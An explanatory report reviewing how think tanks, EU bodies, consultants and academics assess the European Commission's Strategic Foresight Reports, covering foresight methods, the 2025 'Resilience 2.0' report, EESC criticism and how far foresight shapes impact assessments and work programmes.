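# Outside assessments of the European Commission's strategic foresight

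## What is the Commission's strategic foresight, and who assesses it?

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, proposes EU laws, runs EU programmes and plans its own work several years ahead. It has also published Strategic Foresight Reports, one each year from 2020 to 2023 and another in September 2025. In them it explores long-term changes in Europe and the wider world so that EU policy can take account of them. Think tanks, academics, consultants and other EU bodies have assessed both the reports and the work behind them.

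Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, supplies most of the methods. In *What is strategic foresight?*, the JRC calls it "a systematic and collaborative way of analysing different possible futures" and says it does not predict the future.

Foresight differs from forecasting. Suppose a couple who run a village bakery must decide whether to sign a ten-year lease on bigger premises. A forecaster would give them a figure, such as 5% more loaves next year, which they could check a year later. A figure for the next ten years would be much less useful, because too many things could change the village, and nobody can give them reliable probabilities. A foresight practitioner would have the couple describe several ways the village might look in 2036 and ask whether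 the lease makes sense in each.

Foresight has not necessarily failed when a future it considered never comes about. It is fairer to ask whether the bakers left out a future that mattered, and whether the exercise changed any of their decisions. Foresight teams do use forecasts as inputs. The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), for example, contains a projection that the EU will have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023. But people continue to confuse foresight with forecasting. In slides for a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the European Commission (2025) listed "Foresight is not forecasting" among the things its foresight staff had struggled with, along with short-term thinking and the reaction "That could never happen".

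### The main methods

Five terms recur in the reports and in what others write about them, and the bakery will do for all five.

A *megatrend* is a large, long-running change, such as population ageing or climate change. For the bakers, it is the rising age of the villagers. A *weak signal* is an early, uncertain sign of a change that may become important. For the bakers, it is that a few regulars have started taking a new appetite-suppressing drug and now buy half loaves. An *exploratory scenario* describes one way the future could go, whether or not anyone wants it. The couple might write one in which the nearby factory closes and the young families leave, and another in which people who work from home move in from the city and ask for sourdough.

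*Backcasting* starts from a desired future and works backwards. The couple want to hand their daughter a shop free of debt in 2036. To do that, they must clear the loan by 2035, so she must join the business by 2031, so they must find the money for a second wage before then. A *stress test* checks whether a policy would still work in each of several scenarios. Here the policy is the lease. If the couple could pay the rent only in the scenario with the sourdough, they might ask the landlord for a break clause.

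Exploratory scenarios and backcasting answer different questions. Working back from the debt-free shop shows the couple what they would have to do to get there, while exploratory scenarios show what could happen to the plan if the factory closes. The Commission wants both kinds of answer. Its web page *Strategic foresight* describes the discipline as exploring different futures "in a way that helps to shape a preferable future", and a diagram on the page sorts futures into the possible, the plausible, the probable and the preferable. The Commission's idea of foresight therefore includes a political choice about what is preferable as well as open-ended exploration.

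A foresight exercise usually combines several methods. For example, JRC staff wanted to identify the most promising technologies for detecting and removing airborne pathogens. They began with a Delphi survey, a structured questionnaire in which experts judge possible long-term developments. They then held a workshop on the technologies' likely impact and timing, and used scenarios to test them. Other exercises begin with *horizon scanning*, an organised search for weak signals, which experts then sort by how much they might matter.

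### Who does the work

One member of the Commission is politically responsible for strategic foresight. From 2019 this was Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič, who chaired a group of Commissioners on foresight and on Better Regulation, the Commission's rules and toolbox for preparing and evaluating EU laws. In the present Commission (2024–2029), it is Glenn Micallef, the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport.

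Two services lead the foresight work under the Commissioner. The Secretariat-General, the central department that coordinates the others, oversees all foresight activity. The JRC provides expertise through its Competence Centre on Foresight. A Strategic Foresight Network links the Commission's departments, known as Directorates-General. Several of these run their own projects, often with the JRC, including a standing system for spotting emerging environmental issues and a study of what fishers will be doing in 2050.

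The member states take part through the EU-wide Foresight Network, which the Commission announced in its 2020 report. Each government names a "Minister for the Future", and these ministers meet informally at least once a year. Senior national officials meet at least twice a year to prepare and follow up the ministers' discussions, and also cooperate in working groups on particular themes.

The EU institutions also have a joint arrangement, the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), which grew out of a pilot project begun in 2010. According to ESPAS, senior officials from the participating institutions steer it and the European Parliament provides the secretariat. That account is old, since it names as chair the head of the European Political Strategy Centre, an in-house Commission think tank that no longer exists. The Parliament and the Commission co-host an annual ESPAS conference.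 ESPAS also leads a horizon-scanning process, which supplied the emerging signals described in the Commission's 2025 report.

### The reports and what they are for

The JRC's overview page, the European Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports*, lists the themes of the series and, for most years, the study the Commission drew on. One theme, "open strategic autonomy", is the EU's term for being able to act on its own priorities and reduce one-sided dependencies while staying open to trade. Another, the European Green Deal, was the starting point in 2022 and is the EU's programme for reaching climate neutrality by 2050.

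| Year | Theme | Groundwork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Resilience | First lessons from the Covid-19 crisis; prototype "resilience dashboards" for the member states |
| 2021 | Open strategic autonomy | Literature review, Delphi survey, scenarios of the EU's global standing in 2040 |
| 2022 | The green and digital transitions | Backcasting from the goals of the Green Deal; workshops and discussions with over 200 participants |
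| 2023 | Sustainability and wellbeing | Four scenarios of a climate-neutral EU in 2050, each with a pathway leading to it |
| 2024 | No report | None |
| 2025 | "Resilience 2.0" | Recent EU strategies and reports, consultations, a public call for evidence; no JRC study |

The gap in 2024 fell in the year when one Commission gave way to the next. The Commission still calls the series annual.

The European Commission says the reports inform its work programmes, which list the initiatives it plans for the coming year, and its multi-annual programming, or planning over several years. It has had this aim since the series began. In the questions and answers published at the launch, which EUbusiness reprinted in *First annual Strategic Foresight Report* (2020), the Commission promised that future reports would also inform the priorities of the State of the Union address, the speech in which its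 President sets out plans for the year. It also intended to start EU-wide conversations about priorities and to develop a shared set of reference scenarios that would keep proposals in different policy fields consistent.

On its general foresight page, the European Commission describes the purpose more loosely, saying the reports inform "policy priorities and long-term policy thinking". Outside assessors can compare a foresight report with the next work programme to look for a connection, but influence on long-term thinking is much harder to confirm or rule out.

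### The 2025 report

Most recent criticism concerns the sixteen-page report that the European Commission published on 9 September 2025. The Commission uses "Resilience 2.0" to mean preparing for shocks before they come, whereas the EU has so far mainly reacted to them. It sketches a resilient EU of 2040 that enjoys peace, upholds democratic values and looks after people's wellbeing. The report describes three relevant global trends: security has become a concern of every policy since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the rules-based international order is eroding, and the damage to climate and nature is getting worse. It also identifies four challenges particular to the EU: pursuing competitiveness and strategic autonomy at the same time, though measures for autonomy can reduce efficiency in the short run; gaining from new technology while containing its risks; relieving pressures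 on wellbeing, including an ageing population and widening regional disparities; and defending democracy against threats from inside and outside. Short boxes describe early signals of possible change, including OPEC-style alliances that control raw materials and the political use of data from people's nervous systems. The report makes recommendations in eight areas: a global vision for the EU, security, technology and research, the economy and the labour market, wellbeing, education, democracy, and demographic change together with fairness between generations. The Commission calls the report "transitional" and promises a fuller foresight process, with alternative scenarios, from 2026.

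### Who assesses the work

The assessors differ in how independent they are of the Commission. The European Parliament's research service works for an institution whose job includes holding the Commission to account. But the Parliament is also the Commission's partner in foresight, as ESPAS secretariat and conference host, so its researchers are writing about a system that their own institution helps to run. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, does not answer to the Commission either, though it often gives opinions at the Commission's request. The EESC's *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), an opinion adopted in March 2026, followed a referral from the Commission two months earlier. Such a referral determines which document the committee examines, but its members decide what to conclude. Think tanks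 and consultancies are outside the institutions and can write what they like, yet many also contribute to the work they assess. The Commission consulted think tanks for the 2025 report and cited a paper on AI and jobs by one of them, the Centre for Future Generations, which has also sent the Commission its own proposals in its *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*. Spatial Foresight (2026), a consultancy, answered the Commission's call for ideas for the 2026 report by drawing on its scenario studies of European border regions and the Danube area. A firm that sells such studies benefits when public bodies want more of them. Anyone who practises or teaches foresight probably has a milder form of this interest, and so is more likely to ask for better foresight than to question whether the Commission needs any. Academics generally have the least at stake, since universities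 employ them and their careers do not depend on the Commission's goodwill, but scholars also took part in the JRC's study for the 2022 report.

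## Do the reports explore different futures or restate political priorities?

The 2025 report describes only one future, the resilient EU of 2040. Near the beginning, the European Commission writes that "Many divergent scenarios are plausible, including some that seemed unthinkable only recently", but it does not develop any of them. The 2021 report drew on scenarios of the EU's global standing, whereas the 2022 report relied on backcasting. The four scenarios behind the 2023 report all ended in a climate-neutral EU, a goal the Commission had already chosen. The charge that the reports restate political priorities is therefore weakest for 2021 and strongest for 2025.

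### The trouble with backcasting

In March 2023, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, published one of the sharper criticisms, a commentary titled *Foresight is a messy methodology but a marvellous mindset*. In it, a young researcher with a quantitative background objected that the Commission relied heavily on backcasting. For the 2022 report, the researcher wrote, the Commission had mapped out ways to reach the ideal future its own leadership had imagined. This was useful and politically advantageous, "but it is not foresight", because it did not force anyone to consider a different future.

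That goes too far as a definition, since backcasting is a standard foresight method. But the researcher was right that a plan worked backwards from a goal doesn't allow for events that upset it, such as the factory closing in the bakers' village. The Green Deal has since run into this kind of trouble. In its 2025 report, the Commission notes that political momentum for climate policy is at risk in parts of the world and that tensions between sustainability policies and social fairness have become visible. The CEPS researcher had suggested starting with the Green Deal. Foresight experts would help officials imagine how it could go badly wrong and plan their reactions, and officials would revisit the scenarios as circumstances changed.

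In the commentary, the researcher also complains about foresight in general. The organisers of the first exercises the researcher came across used desk research and expert workshops, but did not use data or test their assumptions. A scenario's content could depend on whether an expert had been chatty that day. This is one person's experience of a few exercises. The JRC can partly address the problem with Delphi surveys, such as the one behind the 2021 report, because a shared questionnaire gives talkative experts no more weight than quiet ones. However, these surveys still collect opinions and do not supply the missing data.

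The researcher had wanted to call the piece "Foresight is a scam that everyone should do", but softened the title after talking to practitioners and attending their workshops. The researcher came to value how foresight gets officials to leave their daily work for a while, think about what may yet happen, and build moments into their plans when they can change course. If that is the main benefit, most of it goes to the people who take part. Readers of a published report can share it only if the report describes the alternatives.

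### A foresight analysis or a programme?

*Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (Mario Damen, 2025), a summary of a European Parliament briefing on the latest report, found that the Commission's eight areas of action resemble "a political agenda" more than an exercise in foresight. They echo the political guidelines of the second von der Leyen Commission (its programme for the five-year term) and the Strategic Agenda (the priorities for the EU set by the heads of the national governments).

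The wording of the recommendations supports Damen's reading. None of them depends on how the future turns out. The Commission recommends a simpler, more focused EU budget and cites its own proposal for the 2028–2034 budget in a footnote. It calls a Savings and Investments Union "essential"; this is its existing plan to channel more of Europeans' savings into cross-border investment. It also says the accession of candidate countries should be a priority.

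Agreement with existing policy does not prove that the foresight was poor. If the Commission had tested the Savings and Investments Union against several futures and found that it helped in all of them, it would have recommended the same thing with better reason. But a reader could not tell that recommendation from one that officials had copied from the work programme. Damen also describes the reports as meant to examine both the future and current EU priorities, so some overlap is by design.

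Parts of the report do go beyond restating political priorities. The Commission concedes that the EU's way of governing data and technology can hinder innovation, and its boxes on early signals cover some odd possibilities. But it uses these possibilities unevenly. Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet) and the political use of data from people's nervous systems both have boxes, but only the first comes up in the recommendations.

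Damen notes that the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, do not usually take positions on these reports. The EESC's opinion therefore matters more than an advisory committee's normally would.

### What the EESC wants

The EESC adopted its opinion on 18 March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. In the full text, the EESC's *Opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee* (2026), the committee welcomes the 2025 report but finds it "too close to existing political trajectories". It argues that megatrends are essentially extrapolations of developments already under way, and that a report built mainly on them can miss sudden breaks. It asks for four changes of method:

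- a small set of divergent scenarios, for example one optimistic, one pessimistic and one highly disruptive, each combining several disruptions;
- a written account of how the Commission stress-tested its proposed actions against those scenarios;
- an explanation of the method, including how the Commission identified and challenged its core assumptions;
- where possible, common EU-wide indicators of resilience, such as a digital skills gap index, with which the Commission could compare the member states' progress.

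The written account would help most because it would show readers whether a recommendation had held up when tested or had simply been there beforehand. The indicators would do less for exploration because they would measure progress towards goals the Commission had already set. The EESC itself warns that overly strict indicators would create new reporting burdens.

The committee has its own interests here. It calls itself "uniquely placed to detect weak signals" and asks for a permanent mechanism to feed its views into the Commission's policy cycle. The opinion gives no example of a signal that the EESC caught and the Commission missed, though the committee's members may well notice some changes before officials in Brussels do. Philip von Brockdorff, the Maltese economist who drafted the opinion, made a more modest case to Mazzantini (2026) in *Beyond unforeseeable crises*, arguing that the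 Commission should consult the committee at several stages of the work, not only when the report is finished.

The EESC also does some of what it criticises, taking policy positions that it did not reach by comparing futures. It "strongly supports" the rapid completion of the Savings and Investments Union, asks for more recognition of entrepreneurship and small firms, and calls labour migration an economic necessity. According to the EESC's *Record of the Proceedings* (2026), the one amendment at the plenary session deleted a sentence supporting the "28th regime", an optional set of EU rules for companies alongside the 27 national systems. The committee also wants all the EU institutions to embrace a common long-term vision, so that competing "strategic narratives" do not emerge. This is hard to reconcile with its request for divergent scenarios, which are meant to keep competing accounts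 of the future in view.

The lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence for the diagnosis, because a text that offers something to employers, trade unions and small firms is easy to support. The 2025 report itself is better evidence, since anyone can check the central claim by looking for a second scenario in it.

### An illustration: technology sovereignty

The EESC wants the Commission to stress-test aims such as technology sovereignty, which is roughly the EU's ability to provide or control the technologies it depends on. The 2025 report justifies this aim by noting that three American companies control around 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure, the remote computers on which organisations store data and run software. It also mentions preferential buying from EU suppliers as a possible tool.

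Suppose the EU turned the aim into a rule requiring all public hospitals to keep their patient records with European cloud providers from 2032. A stress test would examine how the rule would work in each of the EESC's three kinds of scenario.

| Scenario | What happens | What the test would ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | Trade tensions ease and the American providers halve their prices | How much extra are hospitals paying, and should the rule lapse when the risk does? |
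| Pessimistic | In 2029 a trade dispute cuts European public bodies off from American cloud services | Which hospitals could move their records within a week, and do European providers have enough machines? |
| Highly disruptive | European providers fall permanently behind and cannot run the best diagnostic software | Do patients lose more from worse software than they gain from secure records? What could the EU offer foreign suppliers in return for reliable access? |

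The last row is based on von Brockdorff's question to Mazzantini about what would happen if the EU permanently lost its technological leadership. After a test like this, officials might well keep the aim but change the rule. They might move emergency departments first, well before 2032, and let a hospital opt out if no European provider could run the software it needed.

In the 2025 report, the Commission calls for the EU to stress-test policies "for their strategic autonomy effects", that is, to check whether a policy makes the EU more or less autonomous. This test would not require anyone to ask whether pursuing autonomy still made sense if prices halved or European firms fell behind.

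The Parliament's research service (EPRS) has shown that the EESC's kind of test is feasible. For *Future-proofing the vision for agriculture and food*, its researchers tested 12 statements from the Commission's vision for farming and food against four scenarios, with the help of a workshop in March 2025. The statements on sustainable protein, digitalisation and reducing strategic dependencies held up in most scenarios. Those on food labelling and rural areas did less well, and the researchers suggested making them more robust. They also found that the vision as a whole looked more plausible in futures where sustainability and social cohesion came first than in futures centred on growth and deregulation. Findings like these, which a list of megatrends could not provide, are something the Commission could use when it drafts a law.

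### How much testing is practical?

Practitioners support more exploration but also see drawbacks. In *European Resilience 2.0*, Kai Böhme (2026) of the consultancy Spatial Foresight finds the Commission's new idea of resilience powerful but ambiguous. Böhme argues that words such as "proactive" and "transformative" are attractive but risk remaining rhetoric. Böhme's main addition to the debate is that border regions, remote islands, shrinking rural areas and big cities face different shocks and have different means of coping, and that a single vision for the whole EU can hide these differences. In its reply to the Commission's call for ideas for the 2026 report, Spatial Foresight likewise urged the EU to explore several territorial futures openly.

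Stress-testing policies against three scenarios for each of Böhme's four kinds of region would mean twelve cases for each policy. Böhme warns of "what-if overload" and points out that rural and cross-border regions often lack the detailed data that a stress test needs. Some aims are also hard to test. Officials can estimate how many hospitals could move their records in a week, but it is much harder to estimate how well a democracy would withstand a disinformation campaign. The CEPS complaint about chatty experts applies to stress tests too, because a workshop's conclusions about a policy depend on who came. These difficulties are good reasons to test only a few important policies, and to do it carefully, but they don't justify publishing no scenarios at all.

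### How the Commission replies

The Commission's main answer is that 2025 was an exception. In its formal follow-up to the European Economic and Social Committee's opinion, which the committee posted in August 2026, it says that the 2025 report was the first of a new term and set the framework for later ones. It does not dispute that the report lacked alternative scenarios, but repeats the promise of a "robust foresight process" that includes them from 2026.

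Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap. The foresight practitioners Borges de Castro and Schmertzing think the EU institutions have more robust tools and processes than in the past. The European Commission's training slides from September 2025 list scenarios among the things its foresight staff produce. The Commission had also promised shared reference scenarios in 2020, and it already had the JRC's scenarios from the 2021 report. The change of Commission in 2024 probably left little time. Politics may also have played a part. The reports are official Commission documents, and readers could easily take a published scenario in which enlargement fails, for instance, as an admission that the Commission expects it to fail.

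The Commission can also point to work that is hard to see in the report itself. *Resilience in a shifting world* (2025), by the JRC's EU Policy Lab, describes a "foresight safari", a workshop and a series of consultations with more than 50 participants, including officials from 34 Commission services and EU institutions. The organisers gave the workshop a list of more than fifty risks to sort into three groups. "Black swans" are exceptional and unpredictable events, such as bioterrorism or military conflict on EU soil. "Black elephants" are well-known problems that people tend to ignore, such as the loss of biodiversity or the EU's growing dependence on digital technology. "Black jellyfish" look harmless one at a time but can suddenly escalate. The JRC's example is vaccine scepticism, which does not threaten public health when only a few people are sceptical but could bring back diseases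 thought to be gone if many are. The participants then discussed what lay behind the risks and where the EU could intervene.

This counters the accusation that the Commission looked only at smooth, familiar trends, since its staff asked people to think about war, bioterrorism and slow-building surprises. But sorting risks is only a first step. Listing "military conflict on EU soil" does not show what such a conflict would do to energy prices, elections and the single market over five years, or which of the eight areas of action would still make sense. That requires combining the risks into scenarios and following them through. The JRC published its account in late November 2025, ten weeks after the Commission's report, which had mentioned only "a participative process within the European Commission". Meeting the EESC's request for a record of the method would have brought the safari into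 the report.

The follow-up responds less fully to the EESC's other requests. The committee asked for a measure of socio-economic and institutional resilience. The Commission instead cites its work on measuring wellbeing and a planned index of fairness between generations, and does not mention the resilience dashboards it produced in 2020. On a permanent role for the EESC, it lists the existing channels, but also invites the committee to comment on each upcoming report in its opinion on the previous one. It "takes note" of a series of points on subjects ranging from capital markets to migration. It readily agrees that the institutions should cooperate closely on foresight, and adds that a five-yearly ESPAS report on global trends allows them to propose a common long-term vision.

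The Commission did not respond to the request for a written account of the stress tests. One reason may be that the EESC made this request in the body of its opinion, while the Commission responded only to the numbered recommendations at the front. There, the EESC had asked for scenarios and stress tests but not for a record of them.

### The scenarios promised for 2026

The Commission has worded its promise in two ways. In the 2025 report, it says that reports from 2026 will be "informed by" a process that explores alternative scenarios, a promise it could keep without publishing the scenarios. It goes further in *2025 Strategic Foresight Report sets out 'Resilience 2.0'* (2025), a news item published the same day as the report, where it says that future reports will "test how different future scenarios would affect Europe" and use the results to shape policies in all areas. This still falls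 short of what the EESC wants, because the Commission could describe how each scenario would affect Europe without saying which of its own policies would fail in it.

The 2026 report is about how the EU can shape its long-term role in the world. The Commission asked the public for evidence between 11 December 2025 and 22 January 2026, and promised a "fresh and comprehensive foresight analysis" of geopolitics, according to the notice reproduced in Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, an entry on a Norwegian website about EU law. Spatial Foresight's reply quotes the Commission's two questions to contributors: which areas of leverage, especially new or unused ones, could help the EU shape its role, and which narratives about the EU could help it do so. Both questions start from a goal and seek the means to reach it, much as backcasting does, and neither covers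 how the world might change or what could defeat the EU's plans. The Commission may be exploring that elsewhere in the process, with the JRC and the member states. As of early December 2026, there is no public trace of the finished report.

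## Does the foresight influence decisions?

The European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, has complained more than once that better scenarios will achieve little if they don't change decisions. In the EPC's *From foresight to forethought*, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fabian Zuleeg and Ricardo Borges de Castro argue that governments often use foresight only to identify problems or risks, without turning the analysis into policies or plans. They want the EU to practise "forethought" instead, which means working out what to do now so that a future problem never develops. They would judge the work by the actions policymakers take because of it, and by how far those actions make a risk less likely or less damaging.

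They suggest nine changes. The main one is to bring foresight staff into decision-making, with a clear link to political leaders but enough independence to tell them unwelcome things. This idea draws on how commanders use military intelligence in battle. They would also have foresight staff continually correct their analysis as the world changes, translate long-term trends into actions for the next few years, and listen to people from outside the usual EU circles. They also want the EU to have room for covert exercises.

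Some of these ideas conflict. Zuleeg and Borges de Castro want foresight to become "much more political", yet critics of the 2025 report already found it too close to politics. Covert exercises would let officials study scenarios such as a failed enlargement without anyone taking it as an admission, but outsiders could not check whether the Commission had acted on the results.

The two also give no example of policymakers ignoring a risk that EU foresight staff had identified. In the EPC's *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come* (2024), Borges de Castro says that the pandemic was no surprise and that warnings about Russia went unheeded. But he does not say whether the Commission's own foresight staff had warned of either, and the pandemic began before the first Strategic Foresight Report.

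### How close foresight is to the top

Borges de Castro wrote that commentary in September 2024, as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was presenting the structure of her second Commission. He worried that foresight inside a large institution can turn into a checklist, "just another process". De Vito and Radaelli also warn, in *Another brick in the wall?* (2023), that organisations may come to treat foresight as an extra administrative step.

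Borges de Castro also regretted the closure of the European Political Strategy Centre, which had worked for the Juncker Commission (2014–2019), and thinks it set back strategy and foresight at the top of the Commission. Most of the Commission's in-house think tanks have served as an extension of the President's private office, including the newer I.D.E.A., which has stayed largely out of public view, but the centre was an exception. After it closed, Šefčovič relied mainly on the JRC to prepare the yearly reports. Borges de Castro calls the JRC's brainpower "unparalleled" but finds it short of agility and strategic sense, and too far from the Commission's leaders. He advised the centre on foresight from 2017 to 2020, so he was partly defending his old workplace, though he admits that it fell well short of his ideal.

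In its place he proposed a "Strategic Futures and Priorities Directorate", permanently attached to the Secretariat-General and the President's private office. An outsider would run it, with the rank of deputy secretary-general, direct access to the President and a seat at the Commissioners' meetings. He wanted that rank because a director-general would be one head of department among many and could not nudge the others. The staff would turn the JRC's research into strategies, run simulations for senior officials and organise a yearly retreat for the Commissioners.

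Borges de Castro concedes that powerful people could capture such a directorate, and that it could get into turf wars, have too many bosses or become as bureaucratic and risk-averse as the rest of the Commission. He answers that people who know about these dangers can reduce them, but that is a weak safeguard. Staff who work for the President every day may find it hard to say that one of the President's favourite policies could fail.

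When Borges de Castro wrote, the new Commission's structure contained no explicit reference to foresight. But von der Leyen gave Micallef responsibility for it, and the Commission kept the networks of officials and national ministers set up under Šefčovič, which Borges de Castro counts as an achievement. *Anticipatory governance and foresight during the mandate of the European Commission 2024–2029*, a study by EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies, also describes continuity with earlier projects, alongside new ones on the practical use of foresight.

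But the foresight post now carries less authority. Micallef is not a vice-president, as Šefčovič was, and he also lacks a power over new laws that Šefčovič had. Before most major proposals, the Commission prepares an impact assessment, an analysis of the options and their likely effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of five officials and four outside experts, checks the draft. According to *Evidence-informed policymaking* (Miller, Danilaviciute and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that the Board had turned down twice could go ahead only if Šefčovič put it to the full Commission. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner for Implementation and Simplification, now has comparable powers and also has to approve any decision to do without an impact assessment.

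### From a promise to Tool #20

The Commission had heard calls for foresight to have more influence before it began its yearly reports. The European Commission's *Strategic Foresight in EU R&I Policy*, a report by an expert group on foresight in Horizon 2020 (the EU's research programme for 2014–2020), was subtitled "Wider Use – More Impact".

In 2020 the Commission promised that foresight would become "an integral part of the Better Regulation toolbox", according to questions and answers reprinted by EUbusiness. It kept this promise in 2021 by adding a chapter on foresight, Tool #20, which De Vito and Taffoni (2023) describe in *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation*. Under this tool, officials should use megatrends to define the problem and scenarios to judge how a policy would perform in future. The Board has also had to look at foresight since January 2020. But departments can still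 leave foresight out without giving a reason, as Miller and colleagues point out.

Academics have paid most attention to how governments organise this work. *Futures in EU governance* (Umbach, 2024, *European Law Journal*) examines the Better Regulation agenda to see how far the EU already practises anticipatory governance, which means building foresight into public decision-making. Umbach argues that forward planning needs a permanent place in institutions. In *What is the role of foresight in impact assessment?*, Radaelli and Taffoni (2022) observe that nobody disputes that foresight and impact assessment are compatible, but that exactly how they can work together is less obvious.

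De Vito and Taffoni compare the EU with Wales and Portugal. A 2015 Welsh law requires 48 public bodies, including the government, to show that they have considered the long term. Portugal's government closed its planning and foresight department in 2012 and set up a new centre in 2021. De Vito and Taffoni find that foresight tends to be piecemeal or one-off, and that governments use it mostly in the early stages of policymaking. Governments have barely started to use it when reviewing existing laws, when officials could ask whether anything had happened that the policy could not adapt to. These findings are plausible, but De Vito and Taffoni rely on earlier literature, including a British government guide, for the claim about piecemeal use. Their own comparison covers how the three governments have organised foresight, and does not establish whether any of them made different decisions as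 a result.

### What officials do with it

Other researchers have examined the impact assessments directly. Anghel (2024), in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, looked at which were supported by a dedicated foresight study. Miller and colleagues searched them for the word "foresight". *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Commission's research department, scored 219 assessments with the help of AI. The Board has published its own figures.

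| Who counted | Impact assessments | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Board, cited by Miller and colleagues | Those from 2023 for which foresight was relevant | A foresight analysis | 55% at first submission, 67% after the Board's comments |
| Miller and colleagues | 122 from 2022 and 2023 | The word "foresight" at least once | 44, or 36% |
| Renda and colleagues | 219 from 2020 to 2025 | A reference to foresight, horizon scanning, scenarios or megatrends | 66, or 30% |
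| Renda and colleagues | The same 219 | Foresight concepts that shaped the baseline or the options | 15–20% |
| Anghel | 63 from 2020 to 2023 | A dedicated foresight study | 9, or 14% |

The baseline is the officials' account of what would happen without new EU action. Officials clearly mention foresight more often than they use it, though the samples differ too much for exact comparison. Miller and colleagues report that officials mentioned foresight in about a quarter of assessments each year from 2020 to 2022 and in nearly half in 2023. Tool #20 probably contributed to the increase.

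The Board seems to have helped too, since some departments added a foresight analysis after its comments, though the quality of these additions is less certain. According to Anghel, the Board has asked officials to use foresight consistently, both in defining the problem and in the policy options. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 143 assessments for the Parliament in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*. They found that many final versions only partially addressed the Board's comments, whether or not these concerned foresight, and that a third of the assessments did not offer entirely realistic alternatives. If officials have in effect already chosen an option, foresight can do little to change their minds.

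Renda and colleagues' examples show that an assessment can mention foresight but make little use of it. In an assessment on information for small investors, officials cited the 2023 Strategic Foresight Report as their source for the €620 billion of extra investment the EU needs each year to meet its climate and energy goals. In one on traineeships, they cited it to support the view that the "structural drivers" of the problem would persist. Miller and colleagues say that in most cases the use of foresight comes close to "box-ticking", and that officials rarely explain who did the exercise, how they did it or what it added.

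Renda and colleagues are more positive. They call the uptake "very significant" and growing, mostly thanks to the annual reports, and they praise the transport department in particular. One of their positive examples is an assessment on roadworthiness tests, in which officials write that their analysis "incorporates throughout all its dimensions relevant foresight tools". But almost the same sentence appears in the department's earlier assessment on the size and weight of lorries, so it looks like standard text. A better sign of influence is the special workshop the JRC held for a proposed law on gene-edited plants. Participants concluded that resource scarcity, health, climate change and urbanisation were highly relevant, but officials might have identified these factors without a workshop.

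The best example of foresight influencing decisions comes from Miller and colleagues. In 2020 the JRC published a study of the raw materials that the EU would need for its strategic technologies. The researchers projected demand under several decarbonisation scenarios and looked for bottlenecks at each stage of the supply chain. Officials preparing a law on critical raw materials later used the study to describe the EU's dependencies. They also proposed improving this kind of foresight and using it to define critical materials in law. Other officials used the study to estimate how much cars would rely on these materials in future. The study influenced the analysis behind two proposals, but it is hard to know whether the Commission would have proposed anything different without it. It also addressed one practical question and was not a Strategic Foresight Report.

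Dedicated studies like this take time and money, and Miller and colleagues' interviewees said that some departments lacked people with the right skills. To spread the work and expense, Renda and colleagues suggest regular reports on whole sectors, with scenarios that officials could use for several laws.

Officials seldom use foresight to stress-test policies, although the European Commission presents this as one of its main benefits. On its website, the Commission says foresight helps to ensure that major initiatives can be "wind-tunnelled" and stress-tested under different scenarios. In most of the assessments that Renda and colleagues examined, officials extended current trends into a single baseline. They very rarely used foresight to check how their preferred option would fare if those trends changed.

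### When there is no impact assessment

Tool #20 doesn't help if the Commission skips the impact assessment, which normally takes about a year and a half, according to Miller and colleagues. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission put together REPowerEU, its energy crisis package, in a few months without a full assessment. Renda and colleagues say the Commission has often used fast-track procedures since 2020. It is therefore most likely to leave out foresight in a crisis, when officials have the least time to consider the consequences of their decisions.

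The Commission's 2021 communication on Better Regulation aimed to embed strategic foresight in policymaking, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), an academic blog on constitutional law. On 28 April 2026 the Commission published a new communication that changed the rules. It says it will work the changes into the guidelines and toolbox gradually, and it is unclear whether Tool #20 will keep its place. The new rules on urgency may matter more. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, objects in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026) that the Commission wants to define further when urgency can justify skipping assessments and public consultations. A narrow definition could lead to more assessments, and so more chances to use foresight, but the EEB fears that the reform will entrench "political shortcuts".

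### The 2027 work programme

By the time officials start on an impact assessment, the Commission usually already wants to act on the problem. Foresight could have more influence earlier, when the Commission draws up its work programme. The 2027 programme came out on 4 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026), the Commission plans to deepen the single market and cut red tape, and to act on defence, Ukraine, housing, climate and democracy.

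Several of these themes also appear in the 2025 foresight report, but that report echoed von der Leyen's political guidelines, which anyone drafting a work programme would follow anyway. Stronger evidence of influence would be a plan for something that the Commission's foresight staff had raised and its political leaders had not, such as rules on the political use of data from people's nervous systems. None of the themes in the newspaper's summary fits this description, although a work programme also contains many smaller items that a summary may omit.

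The public could not see a connection between the 2026 foresight report and the work programme, because the Commission had still not published the report a month after the programme. Officials may have shared early results internally, but if they did, outsiders cannot tell what difference it made.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Counting citations misses some of foresight's influence, because Commission officials may change a plan after a workshop without citing it anywhere. Similarly, if the bakers imagine the factory closing and get a break clause in their lease, but the factory stays open, the exercise will look like a wasted afternoon to a neighbour who doesn't know why the clause is there. Counting citations also wrongly includes cases where officials cite a foresight report to support something they had already decided.

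Zuleeg and Borges de Castro's measure of success would avoid this, but only part of it is practical. An evaluator could find out what policymakers did because of foresight by interviewing them and comparing drafts from before and after an exercise. To work out how far those actions had reduced a risk, the evaluator would have to estimate its probability with and without them, which is seldom possible for the kinds of risk foresight covers.

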